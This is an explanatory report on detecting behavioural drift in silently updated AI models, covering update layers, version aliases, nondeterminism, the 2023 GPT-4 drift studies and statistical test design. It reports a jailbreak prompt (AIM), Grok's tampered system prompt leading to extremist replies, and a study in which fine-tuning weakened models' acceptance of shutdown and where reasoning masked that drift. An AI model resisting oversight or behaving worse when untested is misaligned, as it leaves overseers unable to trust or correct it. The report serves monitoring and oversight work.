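# Detecting Behavioral Drift in Silently Updated AI Models

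## What is a silent model update, and what can it change?

A silent model update is a change to an AI model in public use, or to the system around it, that users are not told about when it happens. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, mostly run on computers controlled by their providers, the companies that offer them online. Users have no copy of the model, so the provider can change it at any time without changing the name they see. After an update, the model may respond to the same question with more refusals, more flattery, a longer answer or shallower reasoning. Behavioral drift is a lasting change of this kind in how a model tends to respond, as opposed to chance variation between answers.

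*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions several ordinary reasons for providers to change a model, including faster software, defenses against new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse) and savings on computing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reserves the term "silent update" for undisclosed changes that materially affect what users see. A wider sense that covers any undisclosed change is more useful for detection, because an observer who has just noticed a change does not yet know whether it matters. Many updates are disclosed. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was making the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, though the model's name stayed the same (OpenAI, 2026).

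### From question to answer

A typed question passes through many components before it reaches the model, and the answer passes through more on the way back. Each component can change independently.

The first piece is the product, meaning the app or programming tool that collects the conversation so far, adds any documents or search results, and selects what to cut when the conversation gets too long. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on October 30, 2026, the step that condenses long conversations began running in the background by default in the company's service for building agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). The change came with a warning that it might use more text. The product also puts a system prompt, the provider's standing instructions, before the user's words.

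Safety filters, often small separate models, may then screen the request and later the answer. These filters differ between companies that sell the same model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply. A router may choose which of several models receives the request. The reasoning effort setting limits how much intermediate working the model does before it answers, so lowering the default can make a model seem less capable even though the model itself hasn't changed.

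An update can also change the model itself, which consists of weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Further training (fine-tuning) changes these numbers, and so does quantization, which stores each one with fewer digits to save memory and money. Providers rarely mention quantization. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, states that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq, a competitor, does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights.

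Faults in the inference software or chips that run a model can change its behavior without anyone intending it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later, it said in its changelog that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

The system prompt is probably the easiest layer to change, and changing it can seriously affect a model's behavior. In 2025, the version of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X ran with altered instructions three times. xAI blamed the February incident on a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Early on May 14, what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" caused Grok to bring up "white genocide" in its replies. xAI admitted that someone had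 circumvented its review process for prompt changes and promised to publish the prompts from then on, VentureBeat reported. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation of the July incident, which was that a software update pulled in deprecated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. Grok praised Hitler during that time. xAI said that the underlying model was not the cause, the news agency JNS reported.

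A silent update can also affect only one way of accessing a model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports tests from October 2025 of how far Grok 4 would validate a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the website, its scores ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, with no documented new version, they ranged from 70 to 75. Through the API, the interface that programs use, the mean was 24.8 both times. Musk had reposted a claim, attributed to sources inside xAI, that the company had updated Grok's system prompts, but xAI published nothing, so that explanation is hearsay. The contrast between the website and the API is much better evidence that the change was limited to the website. Anyone monitoring only the API would have missed it.

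### What a model name promises

Programs request a model by name, at an address called an endpoint, and that name is either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version, usually with a date in its name, that the provider says it will not alter. An alias points to whichever version the provider chooses. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) gives `gpt-4.1` as an example of an alias and `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` as an example of a snapshot. Some aliases are meant to change versions. OpenAI's `chat-latest` follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company re-pointed it on October 7 and again on November 24, 2026. Google also documents aliases that switch to each new stable Gemini model automatically.

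A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic has left dates out of its model names since the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. OpenAI's pages for the GPT-6 models list one undated name for each model and, as Digital Matters found in October 2026, do not state whether the model behind that name can change.

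Even a snapshot does not fix everything that can affect a model's answers. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises constant weights for the life of a model name, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with small visible effects. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) calls a change in how the same model is delivered "version drift" and the replacement or removal of the model "product drift". Pinning a snapshot protects a customer against replacement until the provider retires the snapshot, but it does little about version drift. Both terms describe what the provider did, so neither establishes whether the answers have changed in a way that users would care about.

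### Why identical requests get different answers

Comparing today's answer with last month's would be easy if an unchanged model always gave the same answer. It doesn't, partly by design.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

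Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. The model picks "yes" 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 88 percent of the time at 0.5, and almost always as the temperature approaches zero. A token's logprob is the logarithm of its probability at temperature 1, which in this example is about −0.31 for "yes" and −1.31 for "no". Some endpoints return the logprobs of the most likely tokens along with the answer, which gives far more information than the chosen token alone.

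At temperature zero, the same request should return the same answer every time, but it often doesn't because the model's scores vary slightly. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a study by Horace He, gives an extreme case. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. Horace He's study, published in 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, traced most of the variation to other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with traffic, which can change the order of the additions. Successive requests may also run on different kinds of chip.

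A rounding error is usually too small to change which token the model chooses. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can decide between them, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. When Chauvin and Le Merrer's team sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the logprobs kept fluctuating around their averages. Measuring how large this noise gets for whole answers is a separate task. Abraham and Bucknall caution that the temperature setting can at best steady the answers of one snapshot, and cannot guarantee that the same snapshot will be available next month.

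### Who can see what

The provider has the most information, because it holds the weights, the configuration and the record of its own changes, and can study traffic from all its users. But it can still miss problems. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks.

A business that builds on the model, such as a bank with a customer-service bot, sees only its own prompts and the model's outputs. That view is still valuable because the bank knows what a good answer to its customers looks like. Careful version management covers the code the business owns, but *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that it fails for the hosted model, which the provider can update without changing the endpoint. The business is still responsible for what the model does. Facchini gives the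 example of hiring software. New York City requires employers who use such tools to get an independent bias audit, and accepts the audit for up to a year even if the provider changes the model during that time.

Outsiders, such as academics, journalists and most regulators, can only send queries and read the responses. Researchers call this black-box access, in contrast to the white-box access of someone who holds the weights. An endpoint that also returns logprobs gives grey-box access, which falls between the two. Grey-box access is not guaranteed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no logprobs and does not let customers set the temperature.

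### Has it changed, and does it matter?

The rest of this report deals with two questions that people often confuse. The identity question is whether the served system has changed at all. The behavior question is whether a tendency that matters has changed, such as how often the model refuses or how readily it flatters.

For any prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over possible answers. We write this distribution as $P$ before a given date and $Q$ after it. The identity question is whether $P = Q$ for every prompt. The behavior question is whether one quantity, such as the refusal rate $r$ (the share of a fixed set of requests that the model declines), differs enough between $P$ and $Q$ to matter. If the distributions are equal, so are the refusal rates, but distributions can differ in many ways without changing the refusal rate.

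A model can change without its behavior changing in any way that matters in practice. In their logprob study, Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned small open models for a single step on a single conversation, which changes the weights very slightly. Their test could reliably tell the altered models from the originals, though a user very likely could not. A test that sensitive is excellent for catching a provider that swaps models, but a positive result alone is no evidence that the model got worse.

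Both questions need statistics because of the noise. The usual starting point is a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed, which the observer rejects only if the data would be too unlikely were it true. Suppose a model has long refused 10 percent of a certain kind of borderline request. An observer sends 100 such requests and decides to raise the alarm at 16 or more refusals. If the true rate is still 10 percent, there will be 16 or more refusals by chance about 4 percent of the time, which is the test's false alarm rate. If the true rate has doubled to 20 percent, the test will detect the change about 87 percent of the time, which is its power. Power depends on the size of the change, and the same test would detect a rise to 15 percent only 43 percent of the time.

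An observer who actually counts 18 refusals can also report a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis holds. Here it is 1 percent. (This is not the probability that the model is unchanged, though people often read it that way.)

Raising the threshold to 19 refusals cuts the false alarm rate to about half a percent, but it also cuts the power to detect a doubled refusal rate from 87 to 64 percent. Improving both requires sending more requests, which costs money. The choice matters more in monitoring because the test is repeated. If the test ran once a day on a model that never changed, it would raise about fifteen false alarms a year at the lower threshold and about two at the higher one.

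## What did the first long-term studies of ChatGPT find?

Researchers were measuring silent updates before ChatGPT existed. Google, Amazon, IBM and others already sold prediction services, which label images, recordings or text, for example by identifying a spoken digit. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) sent each of twelve standard datasets to three services in spring 2020 and again a year later. In 12 of the 36 combinations, accuracy changed by more than one percentage point, sometimes downward. The test data were the same both times, so the services must have changed. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell 7 points on one set of spoken digits, partly because it had started to label "four" as "five". The published version, *How Did the Model Change?* (Chen, 2022), gives the same count of 12 in 36.

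The "four" and "five" mix-up is visible in a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true label received each predicted label. Overall accuracy can hide such shifts. The follow-up dataset *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) extended the record to 2022 and found performance shifts in more than 60 percent of 63 combinations. On one set of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy rose by 4 points in a year, but 20.6 percent of its individual predictions changed. The update probably fixed some mistakes and introduced others.

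### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Lingjiao Chen of Stanford University, who led that work, then studied chatbots with Matei Zaharia and James Zou. *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used at the time. The team used the API with its default system prompt, so the results do not cover the ChatGPT website. They set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low.

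The two versions of each model were separately dated snapshots, such as `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-4-0613`. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) had announced on June 13 that the aliases `gpt-4` and `gpt-3.5-turbo` would move to the new snapshots on June 27. It was known before the study began that the versions were different models, and nobody caught OpenAI altering a fixed one. But a developer who used an alias got a different model under the same name, and the announcement did not mention most of the differences the study found.

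The first version of the paper, from July 2023, covered four tasks. The last version has eight, plus a jailbreak test:

| Task (number of prompts) | What the team counted | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number (1,000) | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500) | Correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
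| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| The same questions in a jailbreak prompt (100) | Direct answers | 78% to 31% | 100% to 96% |
| Opinion-poll questions (1,506) | Direct answers | 97.6% to 22.1% | Up 2 points |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Replies that ran and passed the tests | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact matches | 1.2% to 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
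| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% to 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles written as grids of numbers (467) | Exact matches | Up 2 points | Up 2 points |

For every task, the team also recorded the length of the replies in characters and the mismatch, the share of prompts where the two versions gave different final answers.

GPT-4 had become more reluctant to answer. The team labeled the replies to the sensitive questions by hand, and direct answers fell from 21 in 100 in March to 5 in June. The jailbreak prompt, a popular one called AIM that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, worked on GPT-4 less than half as often in June. Replies to the sensitive questions also shrank from more than 600 characters on average to about 140, partly because the June version gave a one-line apology instead of a paragraph of reasons. Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5 gave six more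 direct answers in June than in March, which is too small a change to conclude much from.

### The prime numbers

The result that made headlines was about prime numbers, and it looked far worse in the first version of the paper. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6 percent of 500 primes in March and 2.4 percent in June. Some news stories concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

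All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100 percent by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "composite", without doing any arithmetic. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out this flaw in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four models were guessing.

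Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composites of their own, which produced the figures of 84.0 and 51.1 percent in the last version. The old and new June figures fit together exactly. If the June model got 12 of the 500 primes right (2.4 percent) and 499 of the 500 composites, its total is 511 out of 1,000. It answered "composite" 98.7 percent of the time. (The paper adds this up wrongly, as 99.7.)

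March GPT-4 may have scored 84 percent largely because many of the composites were easy to recognize. If it still got 97.6 percent of the primes right, it must have got about 70 percent of the composites right. The team drew these at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67 percent of which are even or end in 5. A program that called a number composite only if it was even or ended in 5 would therefore also have scored about 84 percent on the whole test. Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this shortcut by choosing composites with no factor below 30, which explains why March GPT-4 did so much worse on their numbers.

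That doesn't prove March GPT-4 used the shortcut. Chen and colleagues had asked the models to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), which raised March GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent. In some transcripts it wrote out a quotient for every possible divisor. In others it listed the divisors and asserted that none worked, which Narayanan and Kapoor regarded as pretending to calculate. It also made errors, such as stating that 4,323 divided by 3 leaves a remainder.

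The happy-number questions are better evidence that GPT-4 had lost something useful. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits ends at 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval. Adding an instruction to reason step by step raised the March version's accuracy from 27.0 to 83.6 percent, and its replies averaged about 2,160 characters. The same instruction raised the June version's accuracy only from 32.0 to 35.2 percent. Its replies averaged about 10 characters and mostly said that the interval contained one happy number. On the primes, the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, roughly the length of "[No]". The June version did not follow the instruction to show its work, and Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this on the primes.

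### Had GPT-4 lost an ability or changed a habit?

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that GPT-4 had changed, but objected mainly to reading the change as a loss of capability. A capability is what a model can do under some prompt, whereas behavior is what it does with the prompt it gets. Developers instill most capabilities during pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat for each update, and then adjust behavior through regular fine-tuning. So a model's habits should change much more often than its abilities. This argument is plausible given how companies built models in 2023, but it isn't a measurement of the June version. To show that GPT-4 could no longer test primes or count happy numbers, someone would have had to try many other prompts and fail with all of them. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring the capability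 out.

The programming task shows how easily the two get mixed up. The prompt asked for only the code. In March, GPT-4 returned bare Python. In June, it returned much the same code between two lines of triple backticks, which chat windows use to format code. Chen and colleagues submitted each reply, unedited, to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Python cannot run a file with those marks in it, so correct programs failed. The number of problems GPT-4 passed fell from 26 out of 50 to 5.

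Narayanan and Kapoor complained that this counted an attempt to be helpful against the model. For the last version of the paper, the team removed everything that wasn't code from the replies and submitted them again. March GPT-4 still passed 26 of the 50 problems, but June GPT-4 now passed 35. GPT-3.5's fall from 22 to 2 percent became a small rise, from 46 to 48 percent. With so few problems, GPT-4's gain of nine could be partly luck, but there is no sign that it had become worse at programming. The first measurement was still the right one for a company whose software ran the replies automatically, because its success rate would have dropped from 52 to 10 percent.

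In the last version, Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the declines happened because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. They tested this with simple requests that need little knowledge. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets about 200 paper abstracts, GPT-4 was scored as complying 99.5 percent of the time in March and 0.5 percent in June. The June model did use the brackets, but it capitalized the first letter of the answer, which the scoring treated as a failure. Other results are harder to attribute to scoring. When told not to apologize or call itself an AI model, GPT-4 complied on 74 percent of the sensitive questions in March and 19 percent in June. It also got worse at following two formatting instructions at once, with a drop of 24 points on one pair, though it could still follow each instruction separately.

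By contrast, GPT-4's score on the Wikipedia task rose from 1.2 percent in March to 37.8 percent in June. The model worked inside LangChain, a popular software framework that expects each reply in a fixed format. In the March example that the team examined, GPT-4 had found the right answer but put it in a form that LangChain could not read. This result does not fit well with a general decline in instruction following. It seems more likely that the update changed which formats GPT-4 tended to use, which broke some programs and repaired others.

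The claim that GPT-4 had become less intelligent did not hold up, and Zou himself told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. The reported changes in behavior did hold up: more refusals, much shorter answers to some questions, and less step-by-step reasoning when users asked for it. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that these changes can hurt users as much as a lost ability would, because they break carefully tuned prompts and programs. OpenAI acknowledged on July 20 that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most of its measures had improved. It also extended support for the March snapshots from September 2023 to at least June 2024.

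### A daily record of one alias

Comparing two snapshots shows how they differ, but not when the change reached users. In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` the same 1,000 questions every day, three times each, starting on March 5, 2023. They had 207 days of answers when they submitted the paper. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each day, the team computed the share of words in the model's answers that also appeared in reference answers.

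This share stayed nearly flat for weeks and then jumped, once on March 24 and once on June 28. To check that the jumps weren't noise, the team computed a z-score, which is the difference between the averages of two periods divided by the uncertainty in that difference:

$$z = \frac{\bar{y}_1 - \bar{y}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is a period's average, $s$ is the standard deviation of its daily scores and $n$ is its number of days. A z-score beyond 2.58 in either direction would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. At the June jump, the average fell from 0.296 to 0.246 and the z-score was −142. When the team split each of the stable periods after March 24 in half and compared the halves, they got z-scores of −1.0 and 0.2, consistent with an unchanged model.

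The June jump came one day after OpenAI's announced switch, which is good evidence that the method detects real updates. The March jump is harder to explain. It was smaller but still large, with a z-score of 17, and Tu and colleagues attributed it to a new version. However, OpenAI described the June release as the model's first update. Either an unannounced change at OpenAI or a change in how the team collected the answers would account for the March jump.

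Either way, the z-score only helps determine whether something changed. A drop of five points in shared words does not mean the answers got worse, since a good answer can use different words from the reference. To measure quality, the team ran 20 standard tasks every month. Between March and April, the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 58.1 to 48.2. Between June and July, accuracy on school math problems fell from 78.0 to 73.4 percent. Most other changes were small, and some were probably noise. For example, the score on an emotion-labeling task rose by four points in July but had lost nearly all of that gain by September.

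### Designing a better comparison

Anyone repeating these studies should use equal numbers of primes and composites, which would expose a model that always gives the same answer. Some of the composites should have no small factors, because a balanced set alone doesn't expose a model that only looks at the last digit. To test refusals, Chen and colleagues asked only questions that a model was not supposed to answer, so their results could not show whether GPT-4 had become better at spotting harmful requests or more reluctant to answer in general. Adding harmless questions on similar subjects would help.

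Studies should score format and content separately. Submitting the model's raw reply to LeetCode shows whether existing software will break, while submitting the cleaned-up code shows whether the model can still program. A study that reports only one of these results can mislead readers about the other.

Comparing two versions also requires knowing how often one version's answers change when it is asked the same questions twice. Chen and colleagues measured this for the opinion poll. Between March and June, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed. When the team ran each version twice, 2.8 percent of answers differed for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version, so most of the 27 percent must have come from the update. The team gave no such figures for the medical exam, where 27.9 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed while its accuracy fell by less than one point. Without them,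 nobody can tell how many of those changes came from the update and how many from chance.

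## How can a real change in behavior be told from noise?

Chen and colleagues ran a null test when they repeated the opinion poll. A null test compares a model with itself, so any difference must be noise. Later studies have measured this noise more widely, and its size determines how many questions a reliable comparison needs.

### How much does an unchanged model vary?

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Few users would call that a difference in behavior. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming. At temperature zero, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote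 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment, and every version was correct.

Comparing scores is therefore better than comparing text. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 test questions, then ran it again with the same setup, with different software, on fewer chips and on older chips. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of the scores changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy never moved by more than 0.14 points, though accuracy on one of the smaller tests moved by half a point. Reasoning models vary more. Kübler and colleagues cite accuracy differences of up to 9 points, reported in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

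Refusals can be noisy too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse or comply flipped at an average rate of 7.8 percent at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. Relying on a single answer misclassified 7.6 percent of the prompts, and the paper recommends at least ten answers per prompt. The noise comes mostly from borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that nondeterminism hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but strongly affects those with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

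Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions does not reduce it. To someone tracking drift, a question whose chance slips from 51 to 49 percent would also look like a complete reversal. It is safer to keep the temperature that users get and average several answers to each question.

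### Which questions, and in what words?

Even a model that always answered a given question the same way would score differently on another, equally good set of questions. If the old and new versions get different sets, the new version can seem improved just because its set was easier. Pairing avoids this by giving both versions the same questions and comparing their answers one question at a time. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two models that solve about half the problems would need to differ by 11 points to be told apart. With pairing and averaging over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points would be enough.

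For right-or-wrong scores, Kübler and colleagues use McNemar's test, a paired test that looks only at flips, the questions one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If nothing has changed, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. When the team stored Llama's working memory in a compressed 8-bit format, accuracy fell by 0.79 points. About 2,280 scores flipped, roughly 1,240 of them losses and 1,040 gains. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about twice in 100,000 tries. If the team had treated the two runs as independent samples, the drop would have been less than two standard errors and easy to dismiss as luck.

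A different 8-bit version flipped nearly as many scores (8.7 percent, compared with 9.0) with no loss of accuracy. The number of flips is evidence about whether the system has changed, but only their direction, from correct to incorrect or the reverse, shows whether it has become worse.

The wording of a question can affect a model's results greatly or hardly at all. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) asked ten recent models about moral dilemmas, sometimes with "approve" and sometimes with "oppose". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning leaned so heavily toward "no" that switching the verb moved its apparent support for a course of action by 91 percentage points. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, however, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 percent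 across four ways of writing the prompt. A drift study keeps its wording fixed, so a constant wording effect doesn't distort the comparison. But an update can change that effect, and researchers who used only one wording per question would mistake this for a change of values. Asking each question in several paraphrases guards against this error.

Paraphrases do not count as independent evidence, however. Huang made 1.35 million requests, but the main analysis covers only 18 dilemmas, so the error bars come from resampling whole dilemmas. A program draws 18 dilemmas at random from the 18, allowing repeats, and recomputes the result using all the answers to each dilemma drawn. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. Treating related answers as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test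 with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

### How many prompts does it take?

Suppose a model refuses 4 percent of a certain kind of harmless request, and an update raises this to 6 percent. An observer wants to detect the rise 80 percent of the time with a 5 percent false alarm rate. If each version gets its own independent prompts, the number needed per version is

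$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.0384+0.0564)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}860$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 is how many standard errors a difference must exceed to keep false alarms at 5 percent, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80 percent power. The term in square brackets measures the noise in single answers. The difference in the denominator is squared, so small changes take many prompts to detect. A rise from 4 to 5 percent would take about 6,740 prompts per version.

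Pairing reduces the noise term to roughly the share of prompts on which the two versions disagree. Suppose that 3 percent of the prompts go from answered to refused and 1 percent go from refused to answered. The refusal rate still rises by 2 points, but only 4 percent of the responses flip, so about 780 prompts are enough to detect the change. If the two versions' refusals were unrelated, about 9.5 percent of the responses would flip, and pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed.

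Correlated paraphrases push the number back up. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote each question in six ways and found that the correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. The number of prompts must grow by the same factor:

| Design | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| Separate independent prompts for each version | 1,860 |
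| The same independent prompts for both versions | 780 |
| The same prompts, six paraphrases per question, variance up by 30% | 1,010 (about 170 questions) |
| The same prompts, six paraphrases per question, variance tripled | 2,340 (390 questions) |

Even in the worst of these cases, paraphrasing halves the number of questions someone has to write, from 780 to 390, but it triples the number of requests.

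Kübler and colleagues suggest saving requests by dropping questions whose scores never change across repeated runs. They ran Llama ten times on 12,032 questions with some randomness added, and 5,604 never changed score. The remaining questions captured more than 85 percent of the score changes that two compressed versions later produced. This makes sense for compression, which mostly changes answers that were already unstable. It is riskier for monitoring a provider, because retraining can change answers that used to be completely stable.

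### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, tested this kind of measurement by damaging models on purpose and checking whether the damage showed up. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot. Each answered three batteries of prompts: 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down access it did not need; 30 questions about whether it would accept being stopped or modified by its operator; and 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The first two batteries used six paraphrases per question. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the replies, and Kaplan defined drift as the change in the share classed as aligned, meaning well behaved.

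To create drift of a known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, from none to all. Kaplan used the version trained only on correct answers as the baseline, rather than the original model, because fine-tuning itself has side effects. In an unplanned comparison, training on correct medical advice alone cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off.

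As a null test, each of the 40 model configurations answered the self-interest questions twice. The two runs typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The models' randomness caused 73 to 96 percent of the noise in the self-interest comparisons, and the classifier caused 2 to 16 percent. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than improving the classifier would.

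The smallest drift that the self-interest battery could detect 80 percent of the time was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Qwen with reasoning on had the lower threshold because it gave the aligned answer about 95 percent of the time, which leaves little room for variation. The harmful-request battery was much less sensitive. The smallest drifts it could detect were 11 to 23 points, so it would almost certainly miss a two-point rise in refusals.

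The table shows how self-interest drift, in percentage points, depended on the harmful share of the training answers:

| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Qwen looked unaffected with reasoning on until 90 percent of its training answers were harmful. But when 75 percent were harmful, the same weights already showed a drift of 30 points with reasoning off. The model's internal activations had also shifted by then, moving 71 percent of the way toward those of the fully harmful model.

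In a separate run at the 75 percent dose, only 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, cutting the measured amount from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of it, but that result is less certain. Qwen does not appear to have been concealing misaligned reasoning behind aligned answers, since that combination made up less than 2 percent of replies. Kaplan thinks the most likely explanations are that training on plain answers mainly changed how Qwen responds without reasoning, and that reasoning can let its original safety training take effect again.

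A hosted model may therefore pass a test at high reasoning effort but behave much worse at low effort. If the provider later lowers the default effort, the drift will seem to appear that day, even if the weights changed months earlier.

Kaplan also reports how much drift could have gone undetected when a test found no significant change. At the 75 percent dose with reasoning on, the data rule out a drift of more than about 3 points in either direction. For Llama trained on correct advice, a drift of up to 8.6 points is still possible, so "no significant change" is much weaker evidence that behavior stayed the same. The 3-point bound is probably too tight. Kaplan ran some of the Qwen models on different servers, which alone moved results by up to 3 points, and discarded replies that hit the length limit while reasoning. When Kaplan cut long reasoning short and kept those replies, a drift of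 about 4 points remained.

Both models were small and open, and the drift was deliberate. Kaplan did not test closed models or providers' updates, and trained only one model for most doses. It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as well in larger models.

### Testing many behaviors at once

Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight batteries after a pilot run that covered seven dimensions of behavior. In the pilot, the overall score of the fully harmful Qwen fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise. Self-interest alone had fallen by about 18 points and oversight by about 16. A single average across all seven would have missed both. (With new questions, the self-interest drop was 12 points. Effects that researchers select because they look large usually shrink when measured again.)

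Testing every behavior separately, on the other hand, makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and an observer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then has a false alarm rate of 0.25 percent, and the paired design above needs about 1,490 prompts per behavior instead of 780.

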